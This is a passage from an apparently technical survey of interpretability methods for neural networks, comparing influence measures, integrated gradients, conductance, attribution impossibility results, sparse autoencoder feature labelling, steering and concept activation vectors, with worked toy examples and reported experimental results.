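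The analyst's choice of distribution determines whether influence is measured on realistic inputs. If she averages over a line from a black image to a photograph, most of the points on it are darkened versions of the photograph. Averaging over them can reveal effects that the gradient at the photograph misses, but it includes unrealistic inputs in the measurement.

Even when the gradient is evaluated only at real cases, it describes a change away from them. In the small network, no inputs between 0 and 1 make D positive while C is 0. But when both inputs are 0, the gradient for D is the effect of raising D alone, which produces this combination.

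Anders and colleagues show how much this can matter. Their example is a bank whose model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds each applicant's taxes as an input, and taxes are always 40% of income. It can then add this term to the score:

1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

The term is 0 for every real applicant, so no score changes. But the gradients for income and taxes are now 400.1 and −1,000, which makes the gradient of 0.9 for gender look negligible.

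Anders and colleagues also proved a general version of this result. If the data vary in only a few of the many possible input directions, then for any model there is another that gives the same outputs on all the data but has almost any chosen gradients. They trained neural networks to do this approximately, and the manipulation also worked on test data. Their results concern inputs, but the same reasoning applies to units whose activations always vary together.

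Distributional marginality doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation, because it requires two models to have the same influences when their gradients agree on the data, and the bank's two models agree only in their outputs. The altered model would respond strongly if somebody changed the taxes entry alone, so one could say that the measure is still correct. But no real application would have such an entry, so this response is an example of the unpredictable behaviour that Leino and colleagues wanted to exclude.

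Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary. The bank's two models then get the same explanation, with 0.9 for gender, about 0.086 for income and about 0.034 for taxes. This makes gender prominent again but gives taxes some influence in the original model, which doesn't use them. Conditional draws have the same drawback when they spread credit across correlated inputs.

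## How influence differs from feature attribution

Influence measures how the output would change if a factor changed. *Attribution* divides the output, or its difference from the output for a reference input, among the factors. Suppose a loan score is 3 × income + 2 × savings, and an applicant has an income of 5 and no savings. All 15 points of her score come from income, so savings has an attribution of 0. But savings has an influence of 2, because each unit she saved would raise her score by 2.

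Leino and colleagues draw this distinction, but many authors use "attribution" for both. For example, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) counts the plain gradient as an attribution method. Conversely, the Shapley values that Datta and colleagues compute are called influence, although they divide a total into shares.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

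When people credit a result to a cause, they usually compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Sundararajan and colleagues represent this absence with a baseline input. For an image it could be a black picture, and for a text it could be zeros in place of the numbers that represent the words. They advise choosing a baseline with a score near 0, so that the shares account for nearly the whole score.

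Integrated gradients averages each input's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the input's change from its baseline value. The small network from the previous section can serve as an example. It computes f = 2C − D, where C = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) and D = ReLU(x1 − 0.5).

Let the baseline be (0, 0), where f is 0, and the input (1, 1), where f is 2.5. As both inputs rise together, C becomes active a quarter of the way and D halfway. The gradient for x1 is therefore 0 for the first quarter, 2 for the second and 1 for the remaining half, for an average of 1. The gradient for x2 is 0 for the first quarter and 2 after that, for an average of 1.5. Each input increases by 1, so their attributions are also 1 and 1.5.

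These add up to 2.5, as completeness requires. Integrated gradients always satisfy completeness, because multiplying the gradient by each small step along a line and adding up the results gives the total change in the function. The gradients at (1, 1) alone would give 1 + 2 = 3, which is too high. In practice, the analyst approximates the average gradient with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

Dhamdhere and colleagues extended the method to units inside a network. The *conductance* of a unit is the part of the integrated gradients that passes through it:

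conductance of unit y = sum over inputs i of (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average along the line of (∂f/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ)

The first gradient measures how the output responds to the unit, and the second how the unit responds to the input. In the small network, this gives:

| | Through C | Through D | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| x2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Conductance** | **3.0** | **−0.5** | **2.5** |

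The influences of C and D are 2 and −1. They don't add up to 2.5, and they don't need to, because they are rates of change.

The difference is clearest when the input is (0, 0). C still has an influence of 2, because raising its activation by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.2. But C is inactive and contributes nothing, so its conductance is 0. That value depends on the baseline, and against a baseline of (1, 1), where C is active, its conductance would be −3.

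Conductance also doesn't depend on the scale of a unit's activation, which is arbitrary. The rescaling that reduced C's influence from 2 to 0.2 leaves its conductance at 3, because one gradient in the formula shrinks tenfold while the other grows tenfold.

### Saturation

A factor can also have a gradient of 0 after contributing a great deal, as in the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which has risen from 0 to 1 but is flat at x = 2. Researchers call this *saturation*. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example to show that gradients violate an axiom they call *sensitivity*: if an input and its baseline differ in one factor and have different outputs, that factor must get a non-zero attribution. (Sarpong and Commey cite raw gradients as a method that satisfies sensitivity but not completeness. This function is a counterexample.)

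Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a blog post by the developers of integrated gradients, describes a real image network that labelled a photograph "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient and adding up the results gave only 0.000046. The pixels this method highlighted most were below a bridge and seemed irrelevant. Darkening the photograph in steps showed that the probability rose steeply at low brightness and was nearly flat above about 20% brightness. Integrated gradients include the steep part, where the boat and its spout of water matter most.

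Some of this flatness probably comes from the softmax, which keeps a probability this close to 1 almost flat even if the raw score is still rising. An analyst can avoid this part of the problem by explaining the raw score instead of the probability, but the units inside a network can saturate too.

### Choosing a baseline and a path

A baseline can hide a factor as well. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel in the photograph matches it and so has an integrated gradient of 0. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this is a problem if the network is recognising a blackbird. Researchers have tried averaging the results for a black and a white baseline, or using photographs from the training data as baselines. Each choice compares the image with something different, so the attributions differ.

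Attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x1 is always the smaller, so integrated gradients assign it all the credit. The Shapley value, which changes one input at a time, assigns each input 1/2. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one seems somewhat subjective.

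They nevertheless claimed that completeness, linearity and two other axioms permit only methods that accumulate gradients along paths from the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this claim is false as stated. The claim relied on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project, where greater demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so negative shares have to be allowed, and then methods that use paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues restore the result for paths that don't double back by adding an axiom that rules out negative credit when the function never decreases. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the method from other sets of axioms. These results fix the mathematical problem, but the analyst still has to choose the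 baseline.

### The dispute over completeness

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that influence can give a unit a score with the wrong sign. Their argument has three steps:

1. The scores of the units in a layer should add up to the output's difference from the baseline output, since the inputs affect the output only through that layer.
2. Influence doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose a layer has a single unit, which computes −x, and the network outputs its activation. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, yet the unit's influence is +1.
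3. The unit's score should therefore be −1, which is its conductance.

Leino and colleagues see no reason to require completeness of a measure of sensitivity, and they note that even some measures that divide credit don't satisfy it. They cite Straffin's analysis of two measures of voting power, only one of which satisfies completeness. Which of the two is appropriate depends on how statistically independent the inputs are. They also object that the axioms behind integrated gradients don't confine the measurement to realistic inputs.

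Their reply is correct about what influence means. A score of +1 correctly means that raising the unit's activation would raise the output, while −1 is what the unit contributed. But Leino and colleagues also rank units by influence and switch them off to see how far the output falls. The objection has some merit against that use, because switching a unit off removes its whole contribution.

Completeness can also prevent an attribution from matching the effect of changing each input. In the small network, setting x1 back to 0 lowers the output from 2.5 to 1, a fall of 1.5. Setting x2 back to 0 instead lowers it to 0.5, a fall of 2. These effects add up to 3.5, but a complete attribution must add up to 2.5, so it cannot match both. Integrated gradients assign 1 to x1 and 1.5 to x2.

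*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also describes completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive, and keeps only linearity. It proves that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. Its method attributes very simple models, which return 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, and adds up these attributions to explain more complicated models. The analyst must still choose how to explain the simple models.

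### Evidence from switching off units

The experiment in which Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off filters in an image network also covered conductance, and they repeated it on a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. These are the correlations between each measure and the fall in the score, averaged over 100 cases for each network:

| Measure | Image network | Review network |
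|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Influence (line version) | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Influence had a negative correlation in the review network. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain that influence leaves out the numbers representing the words, which are mostly negative in this network.

The measures differed even more in a test of how many filters had to be switched off to change the image network's prediction. Switching off filters in order of conductance took an average of 3.7 out of 5,484, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than 10. Switching off the 10 filters with the highest influence changed the prediction for only 5 images.

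This is good evidence that the line version of influence is a poor guide to which units to remove. The experiment didn't make any small changes, so it doesn't show that influence is inaccurate for them.

It doesn't show that conductance is the best guide either, because gradient times activation had higher correlations, although the test favours that product. Dhamdhere and colleagues also object that the product can overshoot. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1.1 and the network outputs only the part above 1. The output is 0.1, but the product is 1.1. (In their own version of the example the activation is just below 1, where the gradient would be 0 and the product would be correct.)

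In another test, they trained a simple classifier on only the filters that scored highest for each of five classes. Over four sets of classes, five filters chosen by conductance gave an accuracy of 69%, compared with 49% for influence. With 20 filters, the accuracies were 88% and 73%. This test is weaker evidence, because a filter can be associated with a class even if the original network doesn't use it.

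### A cheaper way to compute conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues used only 100 images because their computation of conductance was slow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler formula. As the input moves along the line, the effects of all the inputs on a unit combine into a single change in its activation. The analyst can therefore ignore the separate inputs and add up, over small steps:

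conductance of unit y ≈ sum over steps of (∂f/∂y × change in y during the step)

In the small network, C's activation rises from 0 to 1.5 while its gradient stays at 2, so its conductance is 3. D's activation rises to 0.5 with a gradient of −1, so its conductance is −0.5. Influence averages the gradient, while conductance weights it by the change in the unit's activation.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the measure on a network that recognises handwritten digits. In each of two layers, they reset the 10% of units whose activations differed most from those for a black image to their black-image values. They then compared the change in the output with the change predicted from the units' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the gradient at the input times the unit's total change. An older method, DeepLIFT, had an error of 145.7 and took about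 15 seconds instead of 564.

Conductance was therefore no better here than a much simpler product. Completeness guarantees only that the scores for a whole layer add up correctly, so it doesn't guarantee good predictions for part of a layer. A drawback of DeepLIFT is that it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

### The impossibility theorems

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can be no better than guessing. They consider an analyst who knows an input's attribution and wants to distinguish between two ways the output might respond to small or moderate changes in that input, such as rising or falling as the input increases.

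The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. There are two further assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the analyst is interested in. (The proof also works for inputs with many separate values.)
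- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with different behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing for every model. When an analyst uses such a rule to detect a rising output, her lowest chance of detecting one across the models is no higher than her highest chance of a false alarm.

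For a model f with one input, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, completeness makes the attribution equal to f(1) − f(0), whatever f does in between. One model could return x, while another could rise from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5 and then fall to 1 at x = 1. Both give the input an attribution of 1, but raising the input slightly above 1 would raise the output of the first model and lower that of the second. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

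A worst-case theorem might not matter much if the models it covers were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the attribution at x = 1 and the slope there have different signs in 25% to 50% of cases.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction and size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on the three image datasets. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, and people seldom want to know the effect of a single pixel.

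The theorem doesn't show that attributions divide the output badly, which is a different task. It also leaves two ways of predicting a response:

- For small enough changes, the gradient works. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can perfectly distinguish inputs the model is sensitive to from those it isn't, while complete and linear methods can still be no better than guessing.
- For larger changes, the analyst can run the model on altered inputs. If the output can't change faster than the input, their formula implies that five runs are enough to detect an output change of 0.01 within an input range of 0.05 more than 90% of the time. For ten inputs changing together, they estimate about 20,000 runs.

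The theorem still applies to some forms of influence. If the distribution of interest is a line from a baseline to the actual input, influence is the integrated gradient divided by the distance moved, so it gives no more information than the integrated gradient about how the model responds at that input. Shapley values computed from redrawn inputs have the same limitation when they explain a numerical score. The gradient at a single input does not have this limitation, but two models with the same gradient there can still respond differently to a large change.

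Bilodeau and colleagues apply their result to a study of cancer trials, which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. Their caution about this reading is reasonable, since positive and negative effects can cancel out in a Shapley value. However, their theorem does not seem to cover this case, because a trial either applies a criterion or drops it, and the proof requires inputs with more than a few possible values.

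*The Attribution Impossibility* wrongly describes the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, since SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. In the paper's own result, "complete" means that a method ranks every input, which is unrelated to whether the shares add up.

### Attribution by removing combinations of units

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) attribute a network's performance to its units without gradients. They remove units in many combinations and give each unit its Shapley value, the average effect of adding it back. This captures large changes and joint effects that a gradient at one point can miss.

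Dixit and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight *experts* in each of its 32 layers. An expert is a part of the network that processes only the pieces of text the model sends to it. They measured how much each of the 256 experts contributed to accuracy in doing arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. The average accuracy was 87.8% before any experts were removed, and removing a single expert in one of the early layers cut it by 16%.

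They then tested the arithmetic ranking on a separate set of school mathematics problems, of which the full model solved about 65%. Removing the 40 experts that contributed most to arithmetic reduced the accuracy to 0, while removing the 70 that contributed least reduced it by only 14%. This is good evidence that the ranking identifies experts the model needs, because it was computed on different problems. But many of the combinations used to compute each Shapley value leave the network badly damaged. Its behaviour in that state, like its behaviour on redrawn inputs that form impossible records, may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

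### Which measure to use

The question of which factors "drove" a decision is ambiguous. It could be about what contributed to the output, or about what would change it. These are some of the more precise questions an analyst could ask about the small network at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline:

| Question | Measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How would the output respond to a slight increase in C? | Gradient, averaged if the question is about many cases | It would rise by 2 for each unit of increase |
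| How much of the output's rise from the baseline came through C? | Conductance | 3, partly offset by −0.5 through D |
| What would the output be without C? | Switching C off | −0.5, a fall of 3 |
| What would the output be if x1 were 0? | Running the network again | 1, a fall of 1.5 |

Leino and colleagues suspect that influence and attribution have complementary uses, and left the question of which suits which application to future work. Conductance is the better starting point for an analyst who wants to find the units behind one particular decision, because a unit can have high influence without having been active. Influence is more useful for finding units where a small change would alter the output, including inactive ones. Either score is only a prediction of what would happen if the analyst removed or reset a unit, and she can check it directly for a short list of units.

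## Interpreting the influential units

Ranking a layer's units by influence identifies the most influential ones but not what they detect. To find out what a unit detects, Leino and colleagues applied the influence measure again, this time to measure the pixels' influence on that unit.

### From a unit to a picture

"Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks" includes an example using VGG16, a network that sorts photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The researchers took a photograph whose correct label is "sports car", ranked the units in a middle layer by their influence on the probability of that label, and selected the top two. For each unit, they measured the influence of every pixel on its activation, separately for each colour channel. They then scaled the photograph's pixels by these influences so that only the parts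 that matter to the unit stand out. The resulting pictures showed the wheel and the side of the car.

The same step produced the result mentioned earlier for "sports car" minus "convertible", where the most influential unit's picture showed the car's hard top.

In the small network from the earlier sections, f = 2C − D, the gradient of f at (1, 1) is 1 for x1 and 2 for x2, so x1 looks half as important. An ordinary pixel map shows only these totals. The extra step of taking each unit's gradient shows why they differ. C responds equally to both inputs, while D responds only to x1 and lowers the output.

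Leino and colleagues consider their pictures better than an ordinary pixel map of the same photograph at locating the features the network used. This is partly because each unit in that layer receives only a patch of the photograph, so its picture is local whatever the unit detects. The picture shows where the important pixels are but not which property of them matters. A highlighted wheel could mean that the unit detects wheels, round shapes, dark rubber or spokes. Leino and colleagues didn't test their interpretations, which they could have done by editing a hard top onto a convertible, for instance.

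### Switching off units and pixels

They tested the influence rankings more systematically. For photographs from five randomly chosen classes, they set the units in a late layer of VGG16 to zero, starting with the most influential, and recorded how fast the score for the predicted class fell. They did the same with pixels, ranked by integrated gradients. For both units and pixels, they used one ranking computed for the individual photograph and another averaged over its class.

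The class average did nearly as well as the individual ranking for units, but much worse for pixels. A wheel can be anywhere in a photograph, so the pixels that matter in one picture of a car may show only road in the next, while a unit that responds to wheels can be useful in both.

The score also fell faster when they removed units than when they removed the same percentage of pixels. This is weaker evidence for their method, because a unit in a late layer may summarise much of the image, so removing 1% of the units is a bigger change than removing 1% of the pixels. They also didn't compare influence with other ways of ranking units, such as conductance.

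### Small classifiers built from influential units

Leino and colleagues then asked whether a few influential units are enough to recognise a class. They kept the units with the most positive and the most negative influence on the class, set all the others in the layer to zero, and used the result as a yes-or-no classifier. For comparison, they built similar classifiers from the units with the highest average activation on the class.

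The table gives the *recall* of each classifier, which is the share of the class's images that it recognised. None of the classifiers wrongly assigned an image to the class.

| Class | Full network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
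| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

For one randomly chosen class, Leino and colleagues also reported how the result depends on the number of units. They used the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of positive answers that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The whole layer of 4,096 units scored 0.69. The 32 units with the most positive influence scored 0.84, and the best combination, 512 positive and 512 negative units, scored 0.94.

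One likely reason the network improves when it loses most of a layer is that fewer units support the competing classes. The full network recognises a chainsaw only if "chainsaw" scores higher than every other class, so removing those units makes recognition easier. Leino and colleagues also tried many combinations of units and kept those with the best recall, without reporting a check on separate images. Choosing them this way favours the small classifiers over the full network.

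The comparison between influence and activation is fairer because it uses the best combination for each. When units were chosen by activation, classifiers with about 1% of them recognised nothing, and matching the full network took at least half the layer.

As in the toy loan network, a highly active unit can have little influence. A unit that responds to open sky, for example, may be highly active on photographs of pelicans, but if it raises the scores of all classes equally, its influence on the probability of "pelican" is 0. Activation also doesn't show whether a unit supports a class or counts against it.

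These tests covered five classes and one layer of one network, VGG16, which dates from 2014. They can't show how often influence would beat activation for VGG16's other classes or in other networks. They also don't test the interpretations, because the results don't depend on anyone looking at the pictures.

### Removing biased predictions

The same selection of units had a practical use in Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*. A classifier amplifies bias if it predicts one class more often than that class occurs:

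bias = share of cases predicted positive − share of cases that are positive

A model can predict one class too often when it uses many weak features, each only slightly predictive, and most of them point towards that class. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, gives these features too much weight when training data are scarce. In experiments on artificial data, the effect appeared even when both classes were equally common, and it diminished as the amount of training data grew.

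The remedy is to keep the features with the most positive and most negative influence and set the weights of the rest to zero. Leino and colleagues chose how many to keep by minimising the bias without lowering accuracy on the training data. The table shows some of their test results:

| Dataset | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces labelled "attractive" or not) | 7.7% | 0.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
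| CIFAR10 (birds and frogs) | 1.8% | 0.4% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Prostate | 47.3% | 10.0% | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Smokers | 47.4% | 8.0% | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Synthetic | 24.1% | 23.6% | 74.9% | 74.8% |

The CelebA result is impressive because the bias almost disappeared without reducing accuracy. The prostate result is less impressive because the original model put nearly every case in the same class and was barely better than guessing. The method also had almost no effect on the synthetic data, even though that data was designed to have the problem. An ordinary penalty on large weights reduced the bias there to 5.7%, but accuracy fell to 71.4%.

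This is good evidence that selecting units can be useful, but we can learn little from it about the influence measure in particular. The researchers treated the last layer as a linear model, where a unit's influence is its weight. They also didn't need to know what any of the removed units meant.

### Neurons with several meanings

The pictures of the wheel and the hard top are easy to interpret, but many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more things than it has neurons by encoding each thing as a pattern across several neurons.

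Suppose a layer has only two neurons and has to represent three things:

| In the photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 |
| Feather | 0 | 1 |
| Snow | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to wheels and to snow. If it has a high influence on some class, an analyst can't tell from that neuron alone which of the two matters. The full layer still distinguishes wheels, snow and feathers, because each produces a different pattern of activation. But a photograph with both a wheel and a feather would produce the same pattern as snow, so this arrangement works well only if such combinations are rare.

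### Sparse features

The patterns may be easier to interpret than the neurons. To find them, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary model that rebuilds a layer's activations from a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. These directions are *sparse features*. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives a standard version of what the training minimises:

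loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature activations

Each direction has a length of 1, and λ sets how strongly the training favours small sums of activations. In the example, the directions are (1, 0) for wheel, (0, 1) for feather and about (0.71, 0.71) for snow. The autoencoder can rebuild the pattern (1, 1) from wheel and feather with activations of 1 each, or from snow alone with an activation of 1.41. Both are accurate, but the training favours snow because its sum is 1.41 rather than 2.

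Real autoencoders are far larger. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) mostly used autoencoders with 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, and allowed only 32 features to be active at a time.

An analyst can measure a sparse feature's influence with the same formula as a neuron's, by cutting the network to expose the features' activations. Researchers also link sparse features into graphs. But the standard loss for learning these features rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction and doesn't include the network's output, so a feature may have no influence on that output.

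### Automatic labels

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to interpret by hand. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had a language model label neurons automatically, and others have since applied the method to sparse features. It usually has three steps:

1. Collect passages of text on which the feature is active.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
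3. Give the description and new passages to a language model, and check how well it predicts where the feature is active.

A description that fits a feature's strongest activations may not fit its weaker ones, so in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) the labelling model received 40 passages, four from each of ten levels of activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which two language models test each other's labels. The test deliberately includes difficult passages, on which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active.

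*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a check that works in the opposite direction, using the label to generate new text and testing whether the feature responds. This can reveal a label that is too broad. For example, if a feature responds only to snow on mountains, many passages generated from the label "snow" would not activate it.

### How accurate the labels are

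The published scores can be misleading. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 500 sparse features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The features are on Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features. In the site's test, a language model reads a label and a passage with some *tokens* (words or parts of words) marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

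In about 91% of the passages where a feature was active, its strongest activation was exactly in the centre. Chen therefore tried a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the central token is marked. It was right 97.9% of the time, averaged equally over active and inactive passages, while the language models that read the labels were right 83.8% of the time. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks on the inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule would still score 88%.

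A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence for a label, though the labels may still be right and the language models may not have used the shortcut. Chen then used passages cut at random positions, which removed the cue from the centre. A commercial model called Jev predicted the activations of 49 features from their labels, and its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331. With the labels shuffled among the features, the correlation was 0.013. An open model scored 0.194 with the original labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

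The labels therefore contain information, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activation. Some of the shortfall may be due to Jev rather than the labels, since the open model did worse with the same labels.

Even an accurate label may not describe anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models. As a control, they also ran the trained models with each token's representation replaced by fresh random noise, and the labels scored near chance.

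The likely explanation is that a random network still passes on information about the words it receives. Features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. A label such as "the word 'Tuesday'" could correctly describe a feature in either kind of network. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are useful but insufficient, and recommend comparing them with scores from a random copy.

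### Labels based on effects

The usual labels describe when a feature is active but not what it does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both for sparse features in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 language model. For each feature, they found the words in the model's output vocabulary that the feature's direction most resembles. A feature's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are among these words. Its *output score* measures how much amplifying the feature raises these words' prominence in the model's predictions.

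Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in an early layer was strongly active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to 0. Amplifying it moderately did little, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A feature in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about a girl's messy hair. A label based only on the passages that activate this feature might not mention hair.

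In a separate benchmark for *steering*, which means changing a model's activations to direct its output towards a concept, discarding features with low output scores raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their results with lower scores that other researchers had published. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing features only by how strongly their activation correlates with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering. Leino and colleagues found much the same problem when they chose units by activation.

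Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid the separate labelling step by identifying directions through their effect on the output. For each layer of a language model, they calculate:

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

The average covers a thousand prompts and includes effects on the current and later positions in the text. Combining J with the weights that turn final activations into word scores gives a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. Adding a little of the "spider" direction to a layer's activations shows how much more likely, on average, the model becomes to produce "spider" now or later. Apart from some rescaling inside the model, this is the influence formula with one word's score as the quantity of interest and a broad sample of text as the distribution.

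The researchers mainly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and the direction for "spider" was prominent in its middle layers although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time across 50 similar questions.

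They also found that a small part of a representation can have a large effect on the output. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. For each item, they averaged the model's activations when it was about to discuss that item, then split the average into a part made of a few word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Yet swapping them for those of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large change to the remainder.

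A word direction can also be active without influencing the model's output. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish, and the "Spanish" direction was prominent whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. They swapped this direction for the "French" one while the model processed the question. The model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the text in Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages, so finding "Spanish" in the activations wasn't enough to tell which answers depended on it.

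The basic method of naming directions by their effects covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Swaps involving number words often failed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or that the directions for the number words may not match the ones it uses.

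## How the approach differs from concept-based explanation

In an influence-directed explanation, the analyst first finds the factors that drove a decision and then works out what they mean. *Concept-based explanation* usually works in the opposite order. The analyst first chooses a *concept*, a property that people can name, such as "striped", and then asks whether a network represents it and whether the network's decisions depend on it.

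In concept-based explanation, the analyst chooses a concept in advance, so she doesn't have to interpret anything afterwards. But she learns nothing about concepts she didn't think of, and she has to find the concept inside the network before she can measure its effect.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

The most influential method of this kind is *testing with concept activation vectors*, or TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to an image network's "zebra" score. She takes these steps:

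1. Collect photographs of striped things and some random photographs. In one test, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. This is the *concept activation vector*, v.
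5. For each zebra photograph x, calculate how fast the "zebra" score rises as the activations move along v. This *directional derivative* is S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v, which multiplies each unit's gradient by its entry in v and adds up the results.
6. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

A result near 1 means moving towards "striped" raises the "zebra" score for almost every zebra, and one near 0.5 means there is no consistent effect. Two sets of random photographs would also produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

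Step 5 measures influence. If the analyst describes the layer's activations in new coordinates, one of which runs along v, and cuts the network at that layer, the influence of that coordinate in a single case is S(x). Its influence over all zebras is the average of S(x), which equals the sum of the units' influences weighted by their entries in v. In the small network from the earlier sections, C has an influence of 2 and D has an influence of −1, so the direction (0.6, 0.8) has an influence of 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4.

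Step 6 differs from an influence measurement because it counts signs and ignores sizes. In the small network, the direction (1, 0) has an influence of 2, five times that of (0.6, 0.8), but both get a TCAV score of 1. The score can also be high when the average of S(x) is negative. If S(x) is 0.01 for nine zebras and −5 for the tenth, the TCAV score is 0.9 but the average is about −0.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a different measure could account for size.

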